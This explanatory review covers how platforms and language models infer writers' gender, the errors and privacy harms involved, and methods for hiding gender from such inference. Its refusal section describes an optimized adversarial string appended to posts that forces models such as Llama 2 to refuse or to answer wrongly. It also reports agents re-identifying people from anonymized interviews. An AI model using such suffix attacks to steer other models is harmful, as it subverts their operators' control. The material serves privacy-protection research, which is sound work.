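Twitter, now X, guesses the gender of users who have not stated it, using account information, the links they follow and data from cookies. Inverse reported in 2020 that users could see the guess in their settings, and that several transgender and nonbinary people had found that theirs was wrong.

For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues ran a four-day survey on Twitter in May 2020, asking people to check the gender listed in their Twitter settings. Of the 109 who answered, 21 (19%) said it was wrong. These were 9 of the 50 women, 9 of the 55 men and 3 of the 4 nonbinary people.

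The researchers expected Twitter to label gay men as female more often than straight men. It listed the wrong gender for 6 of 24 gay men and 2 of 25 straight men, and they consider their hypothesis confirmed. But with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the expected direction about one time in nine.

The 19% error rate also combines guessed and stated genders. Sixteen people remembered telling Twitter their gender, and it listed 15 of them correctly. Without them, the error rate is 20 of 93, or 22%. But 61% of all respondents could not remember whether they had stated a gender, so some of the 93 may have done so too. The survey also spread through the researchers' own networks, and people who had already been misgendered may have been keener to take part.

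A larger survey by Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (2025), avoided some of these problems. They analysed answers from 1,523 X users recruited in November 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They measured errors only among the roughly 720 who said they had not chosen a gender when they signed up. X had the wrong gender for 72 of them, or 10%.

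| Group | People | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 367 | 47 (13%) |
| Men | 355 | 25 (7%) |
| Straight | 457 | 24 (5%) |
| Not straight | 265 | 48 (18%) |
| Cisgender | 637 | 38 (6%) |
| Not cisgender | 86 | 34 (40%) |

Cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, though the survey classified people as cisgender or not by how they express their gender. The paper reports 52 errors for cisgender people, but only 38 fits its other totals.

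The groups overlap, which exaggerates some of the differences. The first two rows appear to sort everyone by sex, so they include people who identify as neither men nor women. When the researchers removed those people, the error rate fell to 8% for women and 4% for men. Comparing the two sets of figures shows that X had the wrong gender for 33 of the 42 people removed, or 79%. In a regression that included sex, sexual orientation and gender expression, only gender expression was still clearly related to errors.

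The error rate was about half that of the 2020 survey. It was lower for both straight and non-straight people, so a different mix of the two groups cannot explain the whole drop. Twitter's system may have improved, or the earlier survey may have attracted people with a grievance. Neither rate measures how accurately gender can be inferred from text alone, because X bases its guess on a user's "profile and activity".

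### How people react to a guess

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also asked all their respondents, "Should Twitter assume your gender?" About a quarter were neutral. Of the rest, 74% disagreed, though the word "assume" may have encouraged them to. Compared with people the platform had labelled correctly, those it had mislabelled had 37% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer and 68% lower odds of feeling better about being unable to remove the label.

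Many respondents wrote that they were surprised X guesses gender at all, and others objected to the loss of privacy. Some worried that a wrong guess would hurt transgender people, often adding that it did not bother them personally. One respondent, whom X had listed as male and who posted mainly about research and politics, asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?"

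After their preliminary test of GPT-4o on single Reddit posts, Yu and colleagues built a mock social network called The Neighborhood and filled it with bots. They told 262 Prolific participants that they were trying out a new platform. Participants spent at least five minutes posting, commenting and liking. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and offered participants a report of what GPT-4o had inferred about them.

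The 218 people who accepted got GPT-4o's guesses at their age, gender, region and personality. It guessed gender correctly for 78% of them, in a sample that was 52% men. GPT-4o saw their likes, follows and profile details as well as their writing, so this is also not a test of text alone.

People who got correct guesses tended to write that they were "surprised", "impressed" or "freaked out". Some who got wrong guesses had expected them because they had put false details in their profiles, and several were pleased that the model guessed they were younger. Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but they stated this intention minutes after a demonstration designed to encourage it. About one recruit in six declined the report, so the reactions probably leave out some of the people who dislike profiling most.

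In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a program that inferred their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each person rated about 12 of these inferences. They chose half themselves, and the program selected those it ranked most sensitive from the rest.

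Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, yet 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising, and it was 4.8 for the 82 they found least intrusive and least surprising. So people were reacting partly to discovering that the program could work something out at all. The X respondents who had not known about gender guessing reacted similarly.

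Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with ChatGPT but not with the others.

Eighteen people who are comfortable with AI cannot represent chatbot users in general, and they did not rate guesses about gender separately. Many people would probably not mind a chatbot inferring that they are a woman. The large gap between ratings for the chatbot company and for the advertisers is the result most likely to hold for other users, because the same people rated the same conclusions for both.

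### Exposure and misrepresentation

The discomfort in that study came from two opposite sources. Exposure, meaning a correct conclusion about something a person wanted to keep private, accounted for 15 of the 215 conclusions. One participant objected to a conclusion about legal records and gender identity, calling it "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate. Misrepresentation, meaning a conclusion in which people do not recognise themselves, accounted for 22. In one case, a participant had pasted a job advertisement into ChatGPT, and the program treated a detail from it as a fact about that person.

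A more accurate system misrepresents fewer people but reveals the gender of more people who have not disclosed it. If a transgender woman has not told anyone online about her gender, the system may expose her by guessing "female" or misgender her by guessing "male", so she has reason to object to it guessing at all.

Advertising is the best-documented use of inferred gender. X uses it to target advertisements and personalise what people see. Advertising can work well despite errors, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper. A campaign aimed at women can be profitable even if a tenth of the people who see it are men, so the platform loses little money by leaving a wrong label uncorrected. OpenAI has also introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations, according to Monteiro and colleagues, but that does not show that it infers gender to place them.

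Errors do more harm in criminal investigations and medicine. Jaiswal and colleagues describe investigators using text-based tools to narrow down suspects in cybercrime cases. uClassify labels most men's writing female, so an investigator who trusted it would wrongly rule out most male suspects. Researchers have also written programs that search health records for transgender patients. *When algorithms infer gender*, a review of these programs, criticises most of them for sorting patients into "transgender" or "not" as if gender never changed. Even a correct guess is risky, because it can put someone who had told only one doctor on a list of transgender patients.

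Someone who left the gender question blank and finds a wrong label in their settings can correct it only by telling the platform what they had chosen not to say. To see the label on X, users had to go through several menus on a computer and enter their password, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app.

European data protection law gives extra protection to data about sexual orientation but not to data about gender. It is also unclear whether an inferred trait counts as personal data, which people have a right to see and correct.

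### Why researchers infer gender anyway

Researchers who study whether women face more harassment online, or whether people are less likely to treat them as experts, need to know which users are women. They often can't ask, so they infer gender. Sarah Shugars and colleagues compared the common methods in *Categorizing the non-categorical* (2024). They matched X users to American voting records and estimated gender in three ways: from the sex in the voter file, from pronouns and other gendered words in people's profiles, and from human coders' judgement of each account.

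The choice of method for identifying gender reversed one result, according to Rutgers School of Communication and Information's *Research Misidentifying Gender in Online Content May Result in Exacerbating Gendered Disparities*. When gender came from the voter file, men got more attention for their posts than women. When it came from stated pronouns, people who used "she/her" got more than people who used "he/him". Both results could be correct, because the voter file can cover everyone in the sample, while the pronoun method covers only people who state their pronouns, and they may differ from other users in ways that affect how much attention they get.

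People's stated pronouns usually agreed with the voter file, but coders' judgements agreed less well with either. Shugars nevertheless thinks coders may be the best choice for studying harassment and other ways people are treated because of the gender others see in them. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity*, a study of mathematicians, makes a similar case for inferred gender, arguing that both self-identified and perceived gender affect who is represented in universities.

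*Does global health governance walk the talk?*, a study of women's share of delegations to the World Health Organization's annual assembly, inferred gender carefully. The researchers first used titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.", then pronouns and other gendered words in official documents and biographies. They used a name-based tool for only 4.6% of the genders they inferred, never used photographs, and recorded 5.8% of delegates as "unknown". Their one lax step was to accept the tool's answer whenever it was at least 50% certain, a threshold that excludes almost nobody when there are two possible answers.

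*Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* criticises studies that infer academics' gender from their names, because outsiders can seldom reproduce the procedure and most authors don't test it thoroughly for bias. In the comparison where all 139 nonbinary scholars got the wrong label, one tool was also wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, and it misgendered 43% of the Chinese women. Those figures come from a vendor's summary, Agify's *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. Errors like these could make a field look more male than it is, especially if many of the women in it are Chinese.

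Researchers do have one advantage over advertisers, which is that they often need only totals. If they know a system's error rates, they can correct for them. In the imagined Twitch audience of 1,000, a model that identified 50% of the women and mislabelled 8% of the men gave 164 people the label "Female". If w is the share of women in the audience, then

0.50w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.164

and w is 0.20, which is correct even though the model missed half of the women. But the correction is only as good as the error rates. If the model in fact identified only 30% of the women, it would label 124 people "Female", and the same formula would put the share of women at about 10%, half the true figure.

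Errors also shrink the differences researchers measure between women and men. Suppose 20% of the women in this audience and 5% of the men had received harassing messages. Among the 164 people labelled "Female", 100 are women and 64 are men, so about 14% have been harassed. Among the other 836, who include the remaining 100 women, the figure is about 7%. A real gap of 15 percentage points would appear to be about 7, and a reader might underestimate how common harassment of women is.

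This kind of correction cannot recover people the labels leave out. In the X data, users with "they/them" or mixed pronouns got less attention than men or women. The Rutgers School of Communication and Information notes that a study using the voter file could not have identified these users.

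## Tests of ways to protect writers

People who do not want a program to guess their gender can delete revealing words, reword their messages themselves or with software, or hope that the program refuses to guess. To test a protection, researchers apply it to some texts and ask a language model to guess the writers' traits again. The protection works if the model's accuracy falls and the texts keep their meaning.

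### Deleting names and places

Organisations that share text often remove names, addresses and similar details with an automatic tool. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit profiles in their study through one from Microsoft's Azure service. They set it to replace places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and words for types of people, such as "husband", with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. They tested only the five traits the tool supported, which did not include sex.

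Deletion worked best where writers had stated a fact outright. GPT-4's accuracy across the five traits fell from 85% to 44% for those labels, but only from 78% to 64% for labels that a human reader had needed some reasoning to work out.

Later studies did test the Azure tool on gender, and it helped little. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) used SynthPAI, the public set of comments by invented people, and found that accuracy at inferring gender fell from 88% to 82%. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it fell from 89% to 79% on Reddit-style texts, while accuracy on location in the same texts fell from 59% to 10%. This is probably because the tool looks for details that could identify someone, and a remark about shaving or lipstick can suggest a writer's gender without identifying them.

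Counting deleted details can overstate how well a method protects people. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several anonymization methods on 675 court judgments and online texts. A method could mask over 90% of the personal details and still protect as little as 33% of the information from inference. The 33% figure combines 15 kinds of information, including sex. Methods that focused on one person, such as the author, left other people in the text more exposed, which is a problem for chat messages that mention friends and relatives.

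### Rewriting by hand

For *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States what a language model could infer from short comments. They chose 32 SynthPAI comments, each revealing one of eight traits. Each participant read four of them and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait.

Participants identified the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. For sex, they were right between 42% and 50% of the time. Only 8% of participants identified the trait in all four comments, and 14% missed it in all four.

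The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in messages to chatbots, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Those two rates exclude the 22% of comments in which Rescriber found nothing to change. Counting those comments as failures lowers the rates to about 19% and 9%.

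Participants mostly paraphrased, which changes the wording but often keeps the clue. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deleting something worked 63% of the time, and replacing a specific term with a general one, such as "MBA" with "degree", worked 67% of the time. All three rates overstate how often these methods work, because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in the sample.

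In one failed rewrite, a participant tried to hide the sex of an invented man who had written that he enjoyed acting and that drama clubs usually have more women. The participant scrambled the sentences until they were barely readable but kept the words "women" and "stereotypes", and the model still inferred that the writer was male.

In real life, people would disguise their own words and care more about the result. Wang and colleagues also pooled their rewriting results across all eight traits, so the study cannot show how well people hide their gender specifically.

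### Rewriting by software

A language model that can find clues to a writer's traits in a text can also help remove them. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this. A "guesser" model infers the writer's traits and explains which clues it used, and an "editor" model rewrites the text to remove those clues. These steps repeat on the new version until the guesser can no longer infer anything or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

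If someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, each statement gives away how old they are. A tool that deletes only one of them would not hide the writer's age, because the guesser would notice the other in the next round.

On Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words, GPT-4 correctly inferred 87% of the traits from the original text, 66% after the Azure tool processed it, and 42% after five rounds of rewriting. Five rounds of rewriting without the guesser's explanations protected writers less than two rounds with them.

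Fifty people rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The rewritten texts averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preservation of meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the Azure versions. The meaning score fell with each further round, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three.

Three studies from 2026 developed the method further and reported results for gender. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, which also gives the editor a list of the words that a small model attends to most just before it guesses.

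Shen and colleagues had a model work out the purpose of a message before editing it. Their program, IntentAnony, keeps the details that serve the purpose and removes or blurs other details that reveal something about the writer. Someone asking for advice about a pregnancy, for example, has to mention the pregnancy to get a useful answer.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh wanted a program that people could run on their own computers, because sending private text to a company for anonymisation exposes it to that company. They trained a small Llama model by trial and error. The model wrote eight versions of each text, and a fixed copy of it scored each version on how little the copy could infer about the writer and how much of the meaning remained.

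The table shows how often a model guessed correctly before and after rewriting, with location for comparison.

| Rewriting method | Study | Gender | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Yan and colleagues | 79% → 53% | 74% → 7% |
| IntentAnony | Shen and colleagues | 89% → 73% | 59% → 10% |
| Guesser and editor, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Shen and colleagues | 89% → 75% | 59% → 16% |
| Guesser and editor, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 88% → 59% | 47% → 9% |
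| Guesser and editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 88% → 51% | 47% → 7% |
| GRASP, best balance | Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 88% → 42% | 47% → 5% |
| GRASP, most private | Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 88% → 25% | 47% → 5% |

More private rewrites usually lost more of the original meaning. A language model scored how much meaning survived, from 0 to 1. It gave 0.76 to the Claude rewrites, 0.61 to GRASP at its best balance and 0.42 to GRASP at its most private. IntentAnony scored 0.96 in Shen and colleagues' own test, but it left gender easy to guess.

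Rewriting can also remove a writer's style. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) found that a model was much worse at imitating people's writing styles after software paraphrased their profiles, even though the profiles kept most of their meaning. This helps if style reveals a writer's gender, but it is a drawback for writers who want a chatbot to draft e-mails that sound like them.

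None of these methods suits live chat. GRASP can rewrite a text in 0.64 seconds, but a full round, including a check on what a model could still infer, takes 13.8 seconds. In the large Hearthstone chats that Ford and colleagues studied, about 24 new messages would appear in that time.

### Why gender is hard to hide

A model without clues to someone's location has thousands of places to choose from, so its accuracy can fall almost to zero. Without clues to gender, it will still be right about half the time if women and men are equally common, and it can do better if one group is larger. The measure of a protection is therefore how much of the model's advantage over blind guessing it removes.

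If the tests included equal numbers of women and men, TRACE reduced the model's advantage over chance in guessing gender from 29 percentage points to 3, removing about 90% of it, much the same as for location. IntentAnony reduced it from 39 points to 23, removing only about 40%. TRACE's result is less impressive than it looks because the guesses came from an old model, Llama 2. TRACE's reported percentages are also consistent with a test of only 53 texts, in which case the true accuracy after rewriting could be anywhere from about 40% to 66%.

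Gender is also hard to hide because the evidence is spread across what people write about and how they write. Suppose the phrase "my husband" multiplies the odds that a woman wrote a text by 20, and three independent clues in its subject matter each multiply them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the probability that a woman wrote it is 98.5%. Deleting "my husband" lowers it only to 77%. To get back to 50%, the software would also have to remove the subject matter.

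*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* gives the example of a woman writing about which shade of lipstick she likes. The anonymising program removed every mention of her sex, but GPT-4 still guessed it from the topic. The researchers were unsure whether to count her as anonymised. The guess relies on a stereotype and would be wrong for a man who wears lipstick, but it will usually be right. Khan and colleagues similarly found that most guesses about sex from long Reddit histories survived when the most revealing posts were deleted.

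Software can also learn to disguise clues instead of deleting them. In one version of GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised the program only when the scoring model guessed correctly. The program learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that model, but a stronger model could still use them to infer traits. On a set of harder texts, the stronger model got 43% of traits right, compared with 38% when the training penalised every confident guess.

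### Planting false clues

Some programs mislead the model on purpose. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to edit each text so that it pointed to a wrong answer, for example by making someone with a middle income seem poor. Correct guesses fell from 71% to 7% across eight traits, and by at least 90% for sex. The edited texts scored lower for quality than those from Staab and colleagues' method, partly because the judge treated the planted clues as invented content. Frikha and colleagues argue that the writer wants the invented content.

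Misleading a model about the writer works less well for gender than for income or location because, with only two categories, knowing that one is wrong reveals the other. If a model always answers and is right about only 8% of the people who use the program, anyone who knows that they use it can reverse the model's answers and be right about 92%. The program could prevent this by choosing which gender to suggest at random, with equal odds, regardless of the writer's own. The model would then be right half the time, and reversing its answers would not help.

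GRASP's lowest score for gender, 25%, is ambiguous in the same way. If the model answered every time, someone could reverse its answers and be right 75% of the time. If it gave no answer for many of the texts, the protection is real. The second explanation is more likely because the training penalised any confident guess, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

Planted clues protect people by getting them misgendered, and removing clues can also cause misgendering. Llama-3.3-70B seems to have guessed that ChatGPT users were men unless something suggested otherwise. If software stripped every clue from the 1,057 histories in that study, a model that guessed this way would call everyone a man, misgendering all 360 women and none of the 697 men. Its guesses would not reveal anyone's gender, but any system that acted on them would treat every woman as a man. A woman who expects harassment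 might prefer that, but one who wants suitable health advice might not. The gender scores in the table combine women and men, so they do not show which group the rewriting protects or how often it leads to misgendering.

### Getting the model to refuse

A model that refuses to infer a writer's gender neither exposes nor misgenders them. In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked models to profile Reddit users. Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and OpenAI's and Meta's refused none. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a safety filter unrelated to profiling may have caused them.

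Newer models do not reliably refuse either. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-5 to profile the invented people in SynthPAI, it gave the right sex for 93% of them. Someone whose request is refused can also switch to another model.

Yan and colleagues tested a way for writers to trigger refusals. Their program adds a short string to the end of a post, leaving the writer's own words unchanged. It changes the string at random and keeps the changes that make a model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and then "cannot" or "apologize". The string alone cut Llama 2's accuracy on gender from 79% to zero, and it often worked on related models too.

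The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, so the researchers did not use it against GPT or Gemini models. One open model, Qwen 2.5, tended to answer even after starting to refuse. For that model, they searched for a string that produced the wrong answer, such as "Male" for a woman, but this again raises the problem that guesses can be reversed. Anyone who noticed the string could also delete it, and the text would still contain every clue for human readers.

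### Data protection law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Text is anonymous, and so outside the law, only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify its writer. Guessing a writer's gender is not enough by itself to identify them. In the imagined Twitch audience of 1,000, knowing that a viewer is a woman narrows the search to 200 people.

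Gender is more revealing when combined with other facts. Oh and colleagues cite estimates that gender, date of birth and postcode together single out 63% to 87% of people in the United States. For this reason, Staab and colleagues argue that all the traits they tested, including sex, count as personal data.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could still identify people from interviews after the text was anonymized. From 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI, they kept the 53 in which an agent with web search had identified the interviewee. After a standard tool removed names and similar details, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model. Agents identified 10 to 12 when the text was rewritten with Staab and colleagues' method, and at most 7 with Li and colleagues' own method.

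Most of the 1,250 interviewees were never identifiable in this way, but deleting names protected at most about half of those who were. A model can also infer gender from redacted ChatGPT histories, but that is weaker evidence that redacted chat logs may not be anonymous, because a model can infer someone's gender without knowing who they are.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot trace them back to anyone. As search agents improve, more recipients will be able to trace such data.

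The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. Even where an inference counts as personal data, they wrote, people have only limited rights to see, correct or delete it. California's privacy law is more explicit, since its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of a consumer.

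Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed requiring companies to show, before making high-risk inferences, that the data are an acceptable basis for them, that the inferences are relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Under this rule, a company that wanted to label Twitch viewers by gender would need error rates for women and men in its own audience, which no published study provides.
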